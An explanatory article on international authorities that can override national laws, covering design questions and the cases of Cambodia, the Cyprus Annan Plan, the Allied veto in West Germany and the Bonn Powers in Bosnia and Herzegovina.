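# International authorities with the power to override national laws and governments

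## What a fallback override power is

A fallback override power is the authority of an international body to set aside or replace a national decision when domestic institutions fail to act or breach agreed terms. The holder may be a single official, a committee or a court. The country's own parliament and government normally decide, and the holder steps in only after a particular event or finding, called the trigger. The best-known holder is the High Representative in Bosnia and Herzegovina, an international official who oversees the civilian side of the 1995 Dayton peace agreement. The High Representative claims the authority, known as the Bonn Powers, to impose or annul laws and remove officials.

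Writers on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have considered fallback override powers because a model from one country could do harm in many others. The government with jurisdiction over the model's developers may be unwilling or too slow to stop them. Some writers have drafted treaties that would let an international body act in that government's place.

### Four forms of the power

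Suppose a country has promised in a peace agreement to keep its election commission independent, but its parliament passes a bill that puts the commission under the interior minister. An outside authority with a veto can stop the bill before it takes effect, so the old rules continue. If the law is already in force, the authority needs the power of annulment, which cancels a law or decision after its adoption. Annulment is messier because people may already have acted on the law.

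If parliament has never passed a law on the commission and an election is due, veto and annulment don't help, because there is nothing to stop or cancel. The authority needs an interim measure, which is a rule it imposes itself and which applies until the domestic institution adopts its own. Removal of officials acts on people rather than rules. The authority dismisses the minister who keeps interfering with the commission and leaves the successor to decide.

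One office may hold several of these powers. A veto is similar to prior approval, which requires outside consent before a national law can be adopted or take effect. If the outside authority does nothing, a law subject to a veto goes ahead, while a law that needs prior approval has to wait.

### Sanctions, judicial review and outright administration

Most treaties contain no fallback override power. If a state breaks a treaty backed only by sanctions, the other parties can protest, suspend benefits or cut trade, but the state's courts and officials go on applying the offending law until its parliament repeals it. The settlement of the war in Cambodia had both kinds of remedy. Article 29 of the Paris Conference on Cambodia's *Agreement on a Comprehensive Political Settlement of the Cambodia Conflict* (1991) provided for the conference's two co-chairmen to consult its members about "appropriate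 steps" after a violation. Annex 1 let a UN official take the decision himself in some circumstances.

A constitutional court can also annul a law, but it asks whether the law is compatible with a higher norm, and if it isn't, the court normally leaves the legislature to write a new one. The holder of an override power asks whether domestic institutions have failed to act or broken agreed terms, and may then write the rule itself. The same judges can do both jobs. *The Comprehensive Settlement of the Cyprus Problem* (2004), the UN reunification plan usually called the Annan Plan, included a constitution for a new federal state. Article 36(3) of that constitution gave the Supreme Court ordinary review of laws, and Article 36(6) let it take a provisional decision in place of a deadlocked federal institution. This is a borderline case of an international power because the court was Cypriot and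 its only outside element was the three foreign judges on its bench.

Some international bodies govern a territory outright, as the UN did in Kosovo after 1999, so they don't need a fallback power. The current example is the Board of Peace, a US-led body that Donald Trump chairs. In *Resolution 2803 (2025)*, of 17 November 2025, the UN Security Council welcomed the Board as a transitional administration for Gaza, authorised it until 31 December 2027 and asked it for a written report every six months. A committee of Palestinian technocrats is to run daily services under the Board's supervision. It is uncertain how much lawmaking power the Board has taken. Al-Quds' *Details of Trump's first decision as President of the 'Peace Council'* (2026) describes a decision of 22 January 2026 that claims all legislative, executive and emergency powers in the Strip, but the document behind Drop Site's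 *Leaked Board of Peace Resolution Outlines U.S.-Led Plan to Rule Over Gaza*, which bears the same date, was an unsigned draft. In any case, little of the Board's administration is in place yet. In *Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2803 (2025)* (May 2026), the Board blamed the delay chiefly on Hamas's refusal to disarm; by November its envoy, Nickolay Mladenov, was blaming Israel as well. On 29 November Israel agreed to admit a first contingent of the international stabilisation force, but according to The Times of Israel's *Top Board of Peace envoy* (2026), the approval did not cover the Palestinian committee or the new police. A day later the US ambassador to the UN was still urging Israel to let the committee in, according to AsiaOne's *Board of Peace officials brief Trump and UN on Gaza developments* (2026).

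### Consent and Chapter VII

An outside body needs a legal basis to overrule a national one, usually the state's own consent. A government can agree by treaty, or voters by referendum, that a named holder may overrule domestic institutions in defined circumstances. The state consents in advance to the power as a whole, so it cannot withhold consent from individual uses of it. In Cambodia, the Supreme National Council, which brought together the country's warring factions, delegated to the UN "all powers necessary to ensure the implementation of this Agreement". Its members' signatures committed all the Cambodian parties and their armed forces.

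Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can set up an override power without the consent of the state concerned. Once the Council has determined that a situation threatens the peace, it can make decisions that bind all member states. Any permanent member can veto such a decision, so the Council cannot realistically set up an override power over China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Negotiators can also combine this route with consent. The signatories of the Cambodian settlement invited the Council to establish the UN mission and give it the mandate they had agreed.

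Lawyers do not always agree on whether the Council has done enough. In Resolution 2803 it determined that the situation in Gaza threatened regional peace and authorised a force to use "all necessary measures", its customary phrase for permission to use force, but it never named Chapter VII. JURIST's commentary *A Veto You Can’t See* (2026) still treats the authority as Chapter VII authority, but argues that the Council could not validly hand it to the Board. Article 29 of the Charter lets the Council create subsidiary organs that it controls, whereas the Board is outside the UN system, and the Council neither staffs it nor can review its acts. That is one lawyer's reading, and the Council plainly thought otherwise. *The Security Council as Architect*, an analysis from the American Society of International Law, raises the separate difficulty that the people who live in the territory have not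 consented. A state may consent when its population does not, and which consent matters more is a question for theories of legitimacy.

### Seven design questions

Powers with the same legal basis can still work very differently. Seven questions bring out most of the differences:

1. **Who appoints the holder?** The appointing body consists of the states or the institution that choose the holder and can replace that person. Its interests tend to become the holder's interests.
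2. **On what legal basis does the holder act?** It may be a treaty, a constitution, a Security Council decision or some mixture.
3. **What triggers the power?** Anyone can check whether a parliament has missed a date. A trigger such as "obstruction" requires judgement, and often the holder is the one who judges.
4. **What does the power cover?** It may reach one subject, such as the budget, or anything that the holder connects to the agreement.
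5. **How long does a measure last?** It may run to a fixed date, until the domestic institution acts, or without limit.
6. **Who reviews it?** Possible reviewers include a court, the appointing body and a domestic parliament. Sometimes there is none.
7. **Who enforces it?** The holder may have troops or money to withhold. Without them everything depends on whether local officials obey.

### Two fallback triggers: Cambodia and Cyprus

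The trigger is what makes an override power a fallback, and two agreements handled it in opposite ways. The Cambodian one, which 19 states signed in Paris on 23 October 1991, provided for a United Nations Transitional Authority in Cambodia (UNTAC) under a Special Representative whom the UN Secretary-General chose. The Supreme National Council, under the presidency of Prince Norodom Sihanouk, embodied the country's sovereignty in the meantime. When an issue arose between the Special Representative and the Council about carrying out the agreement, the decision moved through a fixed sequence:

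1. If the Council's members reached a consensus, they advised UNTAC, and UNTAC had to comply.
2. If they did not, Sihanouk decided what the advice would be, taking their views into account, and UNTAC had to comply with that.
3. If Sihanouk was not, "for whatever reason", in a position to decide, his power passed to the Special Representative, who made the final decision.

The same sequence governed any power to act that the agreement gave to the Council itself.

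The Special Representative determined in all cases whether the Council's advice or action was consistent with the agreement, so he could refuse to follow the Cambodians even when every one of them agreed. This was a considerably stronger power than the one he held at the end of the sequence. The mechanism was also vague on its most important point, which was when the decision passed to someone else. It set no number of days after which the Council had failed to agree, and it named nobody to judge whether Sihanouk was in a position to decide.

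Besides the fallback power, UNTAC had direct control of foreign affairs, defence, finance, public security and information, to the extent necessary to ensure strict neutrality. In those fields the Special Representative could issue directives that bound all the Cambodian parties. He could also require the reassignment or removal of personnel in the administrative agencies, which is the fourth form of override. The Security Council oversaw him through the Secretary-General's periodic reports. The Cambodian settlement therefore combined a fallback power with outright administration, and such mixtures make the categories less distinct in practice than the definitions suggest.

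The Annan Plan started from a different problem, which was that two communities sharing a federal government could each block the other. The federation would have joined a Greek Cypriot and a Turkish Cypriot constituent state. An ordinary bill would have needed a majority in both chambers of the federal Parliament, including a quarter of the voting senators from each state. The executive, a Presidential Council of six voting members, would normally have needed at least one vote from each state to make a decision. Rules like these protect the smaller community but often cause deadlock.

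Article 36(6) let the Supreme Court break a deadlock in a federal institution if, without a decision, the federal government or its institutions could not properly function or Cyprus would be in substantial default on its obligations as a member of the European Union. The Court could act only if a member of the Presidential Council, the president or vice-president of either chamber, or the attorney-general or deputy applied to it. It had to exercise "appropriate restraint", and its decision stayed in force only until the institution made its own. A footnote gave the example of the Court appointing independent officers, such as the attorney-general, if the Presidential Council failed to do so.

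The bench was to have equal numbers of judges from the two states, plus three non-Cypriots until the law provided otherwise. The first judges would be people whom the UN Secretary-General had notified before the settlement took effect, and those on the constitutional bench would serve for 36 months unless Parliament extended their terms. An International Expert Panel that criticised the plan objected that foreigners would effectively control a court with legislative and executive powers whenever the Cypriot judges split evenly. The drafters would presumably have answered that Parliament could replace any interim measure once it agreed on another. But a community that liked the Court's measure would have had little reason to agree to anything else, so a provisional rule could have lasted for years.

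The Court's power was never tested because the Annan Plan failed at the referendums of 24 April 2004. The plan needed approval from both communities, but 76 per cent of Greek Cypriots voted against it, while 65 per cent of Turkish Cypriots voted for it, according to ConstitutionNet (2019). The result is weak evidence of opinion on the Court itself, because voters had to accept or reject a package that also dealt with territory, property and residence rights.

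### A missed deadline under each design

Suppose that a law authorising public spending must be in force by 30 June, and that the legislature lets the date pass.

In Cyprus, the bill might have failed despite a comfortable majority. The Senate was to have 48 members, 24 from each state, and a bill needed the support of a quarter of the voting senators from each state. If everyone voted, that meant six, so a bill with only five supporters from one state would fail. Nothing would happen automatically on 1 July. If the deputy attorney-general applied to the Supreme Court, the judges would have to decide whether the federal government needed the law to function properly. It probably would if it otherwise had no authority to pay its staff, but it would not need a late law on the national anthem, however clear the missed deadline. The judges might then impose last year's spending limits as an interim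 measure. This measure would lapse if Parliament passed its own law, for example on 15 September, but would otherwise have no end date.

Cambodia had no elected parliament during the transition, so in this example the Supreme National Council stands in for one, and the spending law must be something the agreement requires. No application is needed. If the members cannot agree, Sihanouk decides, and the matter stays with the Cambodians unless the Special Representative finds Sihanouk's decision inconsistent with the agreement. If Sihanouk is unable to decide, the Special Representative sets the spending rules himself. No clause makes those rules lapse. If the members later reached a consensus, they could advise UNTAC to adopt different rules, and UNTAC would have to comply, but only if the Special Representative judged the advice consistent with the agreement. His authority ended with the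 transitional period, once an elected assembly had approved a constitution and become the legislature and the country had a new government. The mechanism did not specify whether his spending rules would have ended on the same day.

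## West Germany, 1949–1955: the Allied veto over federal laws

Unlike the Annan Plan's, the override power in West Germany operated for years on laws that an elected parliament had passed. Britain, France and the United States had governed the western part of the country through generals since 1945. In 1949 a German assembly drew up a constitution, the Basic Law, and according to German History in Documents and Images' *Letter from the Military Governors to Dr. Konrad Adenauer* (1949), the generals approved it on the understanding that German authorities would remain subject to an Occupation Statute. The Statute entered into force on 21 September 1949. Three civilian High Commissioners, one for each power, then took over as the Allied High Commission. (The Bonn Powers in Bosnia share only the name of the city.)

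The Allies issued the Statute under the "supreme authority" they had assumed after Germany's defeat. They did not rely on German consent or Chapter VII, and they could revise the Statute without consulting the West German government.

### The Occupation Statute

CVCE's *Text of the Occupation Statute of Germany (Bonn, 12 May 1949)* (2003) lists nine reserved fields:

- disarmament, with related scientific research, restrictions on industry and civil aviation
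- the Ruhr, reparations, the break-up of cartels and foreign claims
- foreign affairs
- displaced persons and the admission of refugees
- the security, prestige and costs of the Allied forces
- respect for the Basic Law and the constitutions of the Länder, the federation's member states
- foreign trade and exchange
- internal economic action, to the minimum extent needed to limit Germany's dependence on outside aid
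- prisoners whom Allied courts had charged or sentenced

The federal and Land governments could still legislate in these fields after notifying the Allies, unless the Allies directed otherwise or the proposed law conflicted with earlier Allied actions.

Amendments to the Basic Law needed express Allied approval. Ordinary federal and Land laws took effect 21 days after the Allies officially received them unless the Allies had disapproved them, "provisionally or finally".

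The Allies undertook to disapprove a law only if "in their opinion" it was inconsistent with the Basic Law, a Land constitution, the Allies' own legislation and directives or the Occupation Statute, or if it gravely threatened the basic purposes of the occupation. The grounds of inconsistency resemble those a constitutional court applies, but the last ground was much looser, and the Allies themselves decided whether any of these grounds applied.

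Beyond the veto, the Allies could resume full authority, in whole or in part, if they considered it essential to security, to preserving democratic government in Germany or to meeting their governments' international obligations. They only had to tell the German authorities first and give their reasons. No German court or parliament could review the decision, and no time limit applied.

In its Law No. 5, the Commission also reserved the right to annul any government measure that threatened the freedom of the press, and to ban publications it thought likely to harm the prestige of the Allied forces. The law appears alongside the Statute in the Federal Register's *Text of Occupation Statute Promulgated on the 12th May 1949* (1949).

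### How three commissioners reached a decision

The three governments had agreed on voting rules on 8 April 1949. *Dokumente zu Deutschlands Rechtslage* (1950), a collection of documents in a German journal of international law, reproduces them. An amendment to the Basic Law needed the commissioners' unanimous approval, so any one of them could block it. They decided most other matters by majority vote.

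The main exception applied when using, or not using, the powers over foreign trade and exchange would increase Germany's need for US government aid. Each commissioner's vote then carried weight in proportion to the funds his government was providing, which gave the Americans the dominant voice. According to a British Cabinet (1949) paper, US representatives accepted that a simple majority would decide questions of interpretation, which would stop the Americans from invoking the weighted vote arbitrarily.

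An outvoted commissioner could appeal to his own government. Suppose that in 1950 the German parliament passes a law on the admission of refugees, having notified the Allies beforehand, and that the French commissioner dislikes it:

1. **1 March.** The High Commission officially receives the law, and the 21 days begin. If the Commission does nothing, the law takes effect on 22 March.
2. **15 March.** The commissioners vote. The British and American commissioners see no reason to disapprove the law, so the French commissioner loses by two votes to one.
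3. **16 March.** He appeals to Paris on the ground that the decision conflicts with basic Allied policy. The law now counts as provisionally disapproved, although the majority wanted to let it through.
4. **22 March.** The original period expires, but the appeal keeps the law from taking effect.
5. **5 April.** The suspension ends, 21 days after the vote, unless all three governments have agreed otherwise. The law can take effect.

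If his appeal had alleged a conflict with an agreement between the three governments on disarmament or the Ruhr, the suspension would have lasted 30 days, and would have continued after that unless two governments found his grounds insufficient. If a majority decision altered such an agreement, an appeal suspended the decision until all three governments agreed. France had obvious reasons to want this protection on those subjects, and it gave each power something close to a veto over the other two.

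In April 1950 the British and American commissioners, Brian Robertson and John McCloy, outvoted their French colleague, André François-Poncet, over an Allied law to reorganise the Ruhr's iron and steel industries. François-Poncet objected to a clause that let the German federal government decide who would eventually own the coal, iron and steel industries. His appeal to Paris failed.

### The income tax law of 1950

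On 21 April 1950 the High Commission provisionally disapproved a German law to cut income tax. The minutes of the Bundestag (1950), the lower house of parliament, record that Fritz Schäffer, the federal finance minister, had presented the bill at its first reading on 11 January. The Commission had 21 days from receiving a law to disapprove it, so this one cannot have reached it much before the end of March.

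Ernest Davies, a British Foreign Office minister, defended the decision in a House of Commons exchange recorded in Hansard as *Income Tax Law*. The law cut tax rates, particularly for higher incomes, and the Commission expected it to cause budget deficits and worsen Germany's balance of payments. The worry was that Germans with more money to spend would buy goods the country needed to export, so it would need more Allied aid or have to import less food and raw material.

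Davies did not identify which of the permitted grounds applied. The Commission could have argued that the law was inconsistent with the Statute, because the Allies had reserved some economic powers to reduce Germany's need for aid. But income tax rates were only distantly related to that purpose, and a government that disagreed with the argument had no court in which to challenge it.

Schäffer instead negotiated with the Commission, giving it new information on how he would avoid a deficit and assuring it that the government would introduce additional taxes. The Commission then withdrew its disapproval. By 5 May The Spectator (1950) was reporting that he had promised to balance the 1950–51 budget, guaranteed that the law would not hurt the Länder's budgets, raised taxes on luxuries and tightened enforcement. The magazine described the law as "modified", but Davies mentioned only assurances,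 so it is unclear whether the text changed. In either case, the Allies obtained a different fiscal policy within about two weeks while the Germans kept their tax cut.

In the Commons, Julian Amery, a Conservative, asked why the Commission had not held these talks before using its veto. Davies replied that the disapproval had been provisional, to obtain more information. The 21-day rule supports his explanation, because the law would have taken effect automatically if the talks had overrun the deadline, and a provisional veto was the obvious way to gain time. But Davies also remarked that his Labour colleagues disliked a tax cut that favoured the rich. When pressed, he said this had not been a "determining factor". An outside authority can easily mistake a policy that its own voters would reject for a danger to the settlement.

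The Spectator's *The Allies and Bonn* (1950) opposed the veto even though it thought the tax cut unwise. It argued that a democratic West Germany had to be free, within limits, to make mistakes, and that the Allies should reserve firm suppression for any move towards remilitarisation. It also complained that the chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, had done nothing to ease the tension.

The Commission vetoed a civil service law at about the same time, and Time magazine thought that veto made more sense. German civil servants had been a privileged caste since the days of the Kaisers. They held their posts for life and, according to the magazine, tended to see themselves as the people's masters. The Allies wanted a more open service, but their reform efforts largely failed. The federal parliament passed its permanent civil service law in 1953, after the Allies had stopped routinely reviewing laws in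 advance.

The total number of laws the Commission disapproved is uncertain. It depends on whether provisional disapprovals are counted, such as the one of 21 April, which the Commission later withdrew. The total would also leave out bills that ministers changed or dropped because they expected an objection.

### How the Allies gave the powers back

The Allies had promised to review the Statute between 12 and 18 months after it took effect, with a view to extending German jurisdiction. A study group prepared the changes in 1950, but the Allies delayed publishing them until they had agreed with Bonn on the wording of its assurance that it would accept liability for Germany's prewar foreign debts, according to an *Editorial Note* from the US State Department's Office of the Historian. The revision came into force on 7 March 1951, about two weeks before the deadline.

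From that date ordinary laws took effect without Allied review, though the Commission could still repeal or annul them afterwards. It could no longer act against a law solely because the law was inconsistent with the Basic Law or a Land constitution. Amendments to the Basic Law still needed express approval, and agreements with foreign governments still could not take effect for 21 days.

Under the old voting rules, an appeal by one Allied commissioner kept a German law out of force. The revised rules, printed with the other changes in *Dokumente zu Deutschlands Rechtslage* (1951), reversed the effect of Allied disagreement, so that an appeal against a decision to annul a law kept the law in force for at least another 30 days.

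The Allies still reviewed bills in the reserved fields in advance. The federal government had to notify the Commission before presenting such a bill to parliament, and parliament could not pass it for 21 days. The Commission could extend that period, object, or say what the law would have to contain to avoid an objection. The Allies now intervened on these bills before parliament debated them, when the government could change course with less embarrassment.

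The Allies set conditions for giving up some of their remaining powers. They would give up their powers over cartels once the federal parliament had passed a satisfactory law, including rules against new concentrations of economic power. They would stop supervising respect for the Basic Law once Germany had a court that they considered capable of upholding individual civil rights. The Federal Constitutional Court began work that September. The Commission would decide whether each condition had been met, and it retained the powers needed to ensure that the Germans kept their promises.

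The occupation regime ended on 5 May 1955, when a protocol of 23 October 1954 came into force. A later Bundestag paper cites the protocol as the basis for ending the regime. The three powers kept certain emergency rights to protect their troops in West Germany, including the right to deal with a serious disturbance of public order. Those rights were to lapse when German law gave the German authorities similar powers, which took 13 years. The edition of the Basic Law published by IFES, an organisation that supports elections, dates the part on a "State of Defence" to a statute of 24 June 1968. The Allied rights lapsed once the emergency laws were in force.

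### Did the veto help democracy take root?

In West Germany's first years, foreign officials could veto its laws. This power may have helped the country become a stable democracy by stopping undemocratic laws and deterring politicians from proposing them, but its known uses give little evidence that it did. The tax law threatened the budget and the balance of payments, and nobody suggested that it threatened free elections. The civil service veto did have a democratic purpose, but the reform behind it largely failed. Deterrence may have mattered more. This is hard to tell from the record, because parliament would have passed much the same laws whether it feared the veto or had no wish to pass undemocratic ones.

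Foreign troops are a more plausible cause of democracy's survival than the veto, partly because the veto depended on them. The clause on resuming full authority was credible because the Allies had the forces to carry it out. Troops also stayed after the veto ended in 1955, and democracy survived. But the presence of troops is not enough to explain this, because the Soviet Union also had troops in eastern Germany, where the Western foreign ministers expected only a "controlled" election in October 1950. The outcome depended on the kind of government the occupiers wanted, and Western troops could protect elections without giving Germans a reason to value them.

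Prosperity cannot have created the new institutions, because they were already working before West Germany became prosperous. When the Commission vetoed the tax law, a British MP could still point to Germany's "very large number of unemployed". Prosperity may well have won the institutions lasting support during the 1950s, but the Allies were removing their controls in the same years, so the two effects are hard to separate.

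The Soviet threat gave West Germans a strong reason to stay close to the Western democracies, and it also influenced how long the controls lasted. In May 1950 the three foreign ministers said that the division of Germany and the international situation had imposed the occupation regime on Germans and Allies alike. By September their chief concern was the defence of Europe and Asia, and by the end of the year they were discussing German rearmament. It was awkward to keep supervising a government whose soldiers they might need. The Allies may therefore have returned powers because they wanted an ally, as well as because German democracy had met some standard.

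Of the four explanations for why the veto worked, the functioning domestic state is the strongest. Before the income tax veto, West Germany had adopted a constitution, held free elections and formed a government. Its finance ministry could answer the Commission's objections with a new set of fiscal measures in days. The veto worked quickly because a competent government could negotiate and then carry out its promises. A functioning state also suited this form of power, since a veto can block a bad law but cannot administer taxes.

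The veto may still have been useful. Because they held it in reserve, the Allies, and France in particular, could let Germans govern themselves only four years after the war. In May 1950 the Allies said that the pace of further relaxation would depend first on their confidence in their own security and then on Germany's progress towards "true democracy". The veto probably did more to make an early transfer of power acceptable to the victors than to teach the Germans democracy, but we can't be sure from a single country in which all these causes operated at once.

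## Bosnia and Herzegovina: how the High Representative's powers work

The Allied veto suited West Germany because its parliament passed plenty of laws and the Allies objected to only a few. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, after the war of 1992–1995, the usual problem was that parliament did not pass laws, so High Representatives have used the Bonn Powers to write laws themselves. Lawyers still disagree about whether High Representatives have these powers.

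### A state with many ways to block a law

The Dayton agreement kept Bosnia and Herzegovina as one state but divided it into two entities, each with its own parliament and government. Bosniaks and Croats share the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Serbs dominate Republika Srpska. The small Brčko District belongs to both entities and came under a separate international supervisor. Under the constitution, Annex 4 of the agreement, Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs are the "constituent peoples", and the representatives of each can block state decisions.

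*The functioning of democratic institutions in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (Németh and Hispán 2025), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, describes how state laws can be blocked. A state law has to pass two chambers with equal powers. The House of Representatives has 42 elected members, and the House of Peoples has 15 delegates, five from each of the three peoples. Any of these peoples can declare that a bill threatens its vital national interest. Two-thirds of the members from either entity can also veto a bill, which in practice matters mainly to Republika Srpska.

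Delegates can achieve the same result by staying away, without voting against a bill or explaining what is wrong with it. The House of Peoples needs nine delegates for a valid session, including at least three from each people, so three Croats can stop all its work by not attending. On 3 November 2025, while the two rapporteurs were visiting Sarajevo, three Croat delegates did not attend and the House had to postpone its session.

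The Annan Plan for Cyprus would have let a court break such deadlocks. The Bosnian constitution has no clause that lets anyone pass a law in parliament's place, so an outsider needed authority from elsewhere in the Dayton agreement to do so.

### Annex 10

In Annex 10, Bosnia and Herzegovina, its two entities, Croatia and the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia asked for a High Representative. *Annex 10*, as published by the Office of the High Representative (OHR), gives him mostly coordinating tasks. He monitors how the parties carry out the settlement, keeps in touch with them, guides the civilian organisations working in the country and reports to governments and the UN. He is to "facilitate" the resolution of difficulties as he judges necessary. He has no authority over the NATO-led military force.

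Article V of Annex 10 makes the High Representative "the final authority in theater" on what "this Agreement" means. "This Agreement" is Annex 10 itself, which is mostly about his own job, so he has the final say on how far his mandate extends. The annex does not mention making laws, annulling them or dismissing anyone.

More than 40 countries chose the first High Representative, Carl Bildt of Sweden, at a conference in London in December 1995. The same conference set up the Peace Implementation Council (PIC), an informal group of 55 states and organisations that supports the agreement. A smaller Steering Board gives the High Representative political guidance and appoints his successors.

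When Carlos Westendorp of Spain replaced Bildt in June 1997, the UN Security Council (1997) agreed to his designation in Resolution 1112 and reaffirmed that he was the final authority on interpreting Annex 10. In a dispute he could give his interpretation and make public recommendations, but these powers fell short of imposing a law.

### The Bonn conclusions

Westendorp wanted more. When the PIC met in Bonn on 9 and 10 December 1997, he asked it to support a stronger reading of Article V, according to OHR's *Statement to the Media PIC Proceedings 9 December 1997* (1997). It did. In section XI of OHR's *PIC Bonn Conclusions*, the PIC "welcomes the High Representative's intention" to use his final authority to make binding decisions, "as he judges necessary", on three kinds of issue:

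- the timing, location and chairmanship of meetings of the state's common institutions
- "interim measures to take effect when parties are unable to reach agreement", which last until the Presidency or the Council of Ministers adopts its own decision consistent with the peace agreement
- other measures to ensure that the parties carry out the agreement and that the common institutions run smoothly, which may include "actions against" officials who miss meetings without good cause or whom the High Representative finds in breach of their legal commitments

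The wording on interim measures describes a fallback power that applies when the parties fail to agree. The clause mentions the Presidency and the Council of Ministers, which are both executive bodies, but it does not mention parliament or legislation. High Representatives have nonetheless imposed many laws since.

The power to take "other measures" has hardly any limit. The High Representative decides both whether an official has broken a commitment and what to do about it. He does not have to wait for a deadline or for someone to apply to him, as the Cypriot court would have had to.

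Elsewhere in the same conclusions, the PIC demanded laws on citizenship, travel documents and the Council of Ministers by 15 December. It also invited Westendorp to start a process for choosing a new flag if the parties had not agreed on one by 31 December. OHR's *Statement to the Media* (1997), issued the day after the conference, reported that PIC members expected him to use his powers to enforce these deadlines and would back him when he did.

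### Does the power have a legal basis?

The PIC's wording matters to this dispute because it welcomed Westendorp's intention to use the power without claiming to grant it. In theory, he already had the power under Article V and had only announced that he would use it. But the OHR's statement of 11 December described his mandate as "strengthened to enable binding arbitration", which is an odd way to describe a power he already held.

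Supporters of the power start with Annex 10, in which the parties gave the High Representative the final say on interpretation and promised in Article IV to cooperate fully with him. They argue that his interpretation would not be final if the parties could ignore it whenever they disliked it. They add that the Security Council has repeatedly endorsed his role. In OHR's *67th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2025), Christian Schmidt, then High Representative, wrote that Council resolutions under Chapter VII had affirmed his final authority, "which includes the authority to make binding decisions" on the issues that the PIC had elaborated at Bonn. Németh and Hispán similarly describe the office as an enforcement measure under Chapter VII that an informal group of states set up with the Council's authorisation.

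Critics answer that interpreting an agreement is different from legislating under it. A High Representative might settle what "facilitate" means, but that would not easily justify enacting a complete citizenship law. Banning (2014), in *The 'Bonn Powers' of the High Representative in Bosnia Herzegovina*, tested several possible foundations for the powers, including the mandate under the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, conferral by the Security Council, and the doctrine of implied powers, under which an international body may have powers that its founding text does not list but that it needs for its functions. He concluded that the Bonn powers "do not qualify as a legal power" and called them a legal fiction.

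A separate difficulty is that Dayton does not mention the PIC. Pepić (2025) argues in *Bonn Voyage* that the Bonn powers therefore had no legal basis in the agreement. Supporters can reply that the PIC only approved a reading of Article V and did not need the authority to enlarge the mandate. If so, the PIC did not overstep, but the legal case for the powers depends entirely on Article V and the Security Council.

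Critics dispute the Council's contribution too. Its resolutions between 1999 and 2014 "reaffirmed" the Bonn conclusions, and an article in New Eastern Europe (2025) treats this as political support. When the Council wanted to give an international mission binding authority, as in Kosovo, it did so clearly. Pepić points out that the Council dropped the Bonn conclusions from the operative parts of its resolutions after 2015 and never endorsed Schmidt's appointment in 2021.

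The argument from long acceptance is weaker than it first appears, because Bosnian officials who refused to apply an imposed law risked dismissal. States' later conduct can help to show what a treaty means, and officials have applied imposed laws for more than two decades, but obedience under that threat is poor evidence of agreement.

The Council's resolutions are the supporters' best argument. Its members knew that High Representatives were imposing laws and dismissing elected politicians, and for about 15 years they kept reaffirming the document used to justify this. They probably meant to give the practice some support. However, they never expressly authorised the powers, although one sentence doing so would have settled the dispute.

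A power can also be legitimate in a broader sense even if its legal basis is doubtful. Szewczyk's *The EU in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2010) analysed all the High Representative's decisions to that date. It found the use of the powers generally legitimate but criticised some decisions as inconsistent with Dayton, according to the summary in the Nuhanovic Foundation's *European Union Institute for Security Studies Paper*.

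### How often High Representatives have used the powers

High Representatives had issued almost 1,000 decisions by November 2025, according to Pepić. Most date from a short period. Peace Accords Matrix's *Verification/Monitoring Mechanism* gives yearly totals up to 2005:

| Year | Decisions | High Representative |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 29 | Carlos Westendorp |
| 1999 | 90 | Westendorp; Wolfgang Petritsch from August |
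| 2000 | 86 | Petritsch |
| 2001 | 86 | Petritsch |
| 2002 | 153 | Petritsch; Paddy Ashdown from 27 May |
| 2003 | 96 | Ashdown |
| 2004 | 158 | Ashdown |
| 2005 | 91 | Ashdown |

The identical figures for 2000 and 2001 may be a copying error. If they are right, the table totals 789 decisions, roughly four-fifths of all those issued by late 2025. Ashdown, a British politician, issued 345 in his three full calendar years, an average of 115 a year. The remaining 200 or so decisions, spread over the two decades after 2005, average about ten a year.

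OHR's *Decisions of the High Representative* sorts them into eight categories:

- state symbols, state-level matters and constitutional issues
- the economy
- judicial reform
- the Federation, the city of Mostar and the surrounding canton
- removals and suspensions from office
- restructuring of the media
- property laws, the return of refugees and reconciliation
- people indicted for war crimes

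The early entries include a decision of 27 March 1998 on the design of banknotes and one of 2 April on flying the national flag. Three peoples who had just fought a war could be expected to disagree on both, and the country could not easily go without a currency until they agreed.

The total number of decisions is a rough measure of how much the High Representatives intervened, because it counts a decision that rewrites an entity's constitution the same as one that suspends a single judge. It also includes decisions that lift earlier penalties. By 2004 the office had dismissed 139 officials, including judges, ministers, members of parliament and Nikola Poplašen, the president of Republika Srpska.

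### An imposed law: citizenship in 1997

The first law a High Representative imposed governed citizenship of Bosnia and Herzegovina. At a meeting in Sintra, Portugal, in May 1997, the PIC's Steering Board had obtained commitments from the Bosnian authorities on citizenship and travel documents, but the authorities had still not passed the laws by December.

On the evening before the Bonn conference opened, the three members of the Presidency, one from each people, agreed on a common passport, a citizenship law and a law on the Council of Ministers. The PIC then demanded that parliament adopt the citizenship law by 15 December, and set out the wording of one disputed provision, Article 38(2), in an annex. If parliament did not comply, the High Representative was to take "appropriate measures".

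Parliament missed the deadline, and on 16 December Westendorp imposed the law. It appeared in the official gazette like any other law and entered into force on 1 January 1998. The PIC had also urged its members to recognise only passports that complied with the new travel rules from 1 June 1998, so Bosnian politicians who rejected the law at home had little control over which passports other countries accepted.

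The missed deadline was a clear trigger, but the PIC had given parliament only five days after the conference ended. A parliament with so many vetoes was unlikely to pass anything in that time, even with the Presidency's agreement, so the missed deadline is weak evidence that parliament could not have passed the law with a few more weeks.

Westendorp imposed the law on an interim basis, until parliament adopted it without amendments or conditions. High Representatives made this their usual formula, and Pepić quotes the words "without amendment or conditions" from a 2023 decision on the criminal code. The formula requires parliament to adopt the High Representative's decision, whereas under the Bonn conclusions an interim measure lasts until domestic institutions adopt their own decision consistent with the peace agreement.

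If the Bosniak, Croat and Serb parties had agreed in 1998 on a citizenship law with different rules on dual nationality, the Bonn wording suggests that their rules should have replaced Westendorp's, as long as they were consistent with Dayton. Under his formula, parliament would first have had to pass his text unchanged. In practice, parliament can eventually come to treat an imposed law like any other, and it has since amended the citizenship law. But the formula gave politicians a reason to leave an imposed law alone, because adopting it meant taking responsibility for every word.

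### When the Constitutional Court reviewed imposed laws

Bosnia's Constitutional Court has nine judges. The Federation's House of Representatives chooses four, the National Assembly of Republika Srpska chooses two, and the president of the European Court of Human Rights chooses three, who come from abroad. In case U 9/00, in 2000, the Court had to decide whether it could review a law that Petritsch had decreed and no Bosnian parliament had passed. The law, issued in January of that year, created a state border service.

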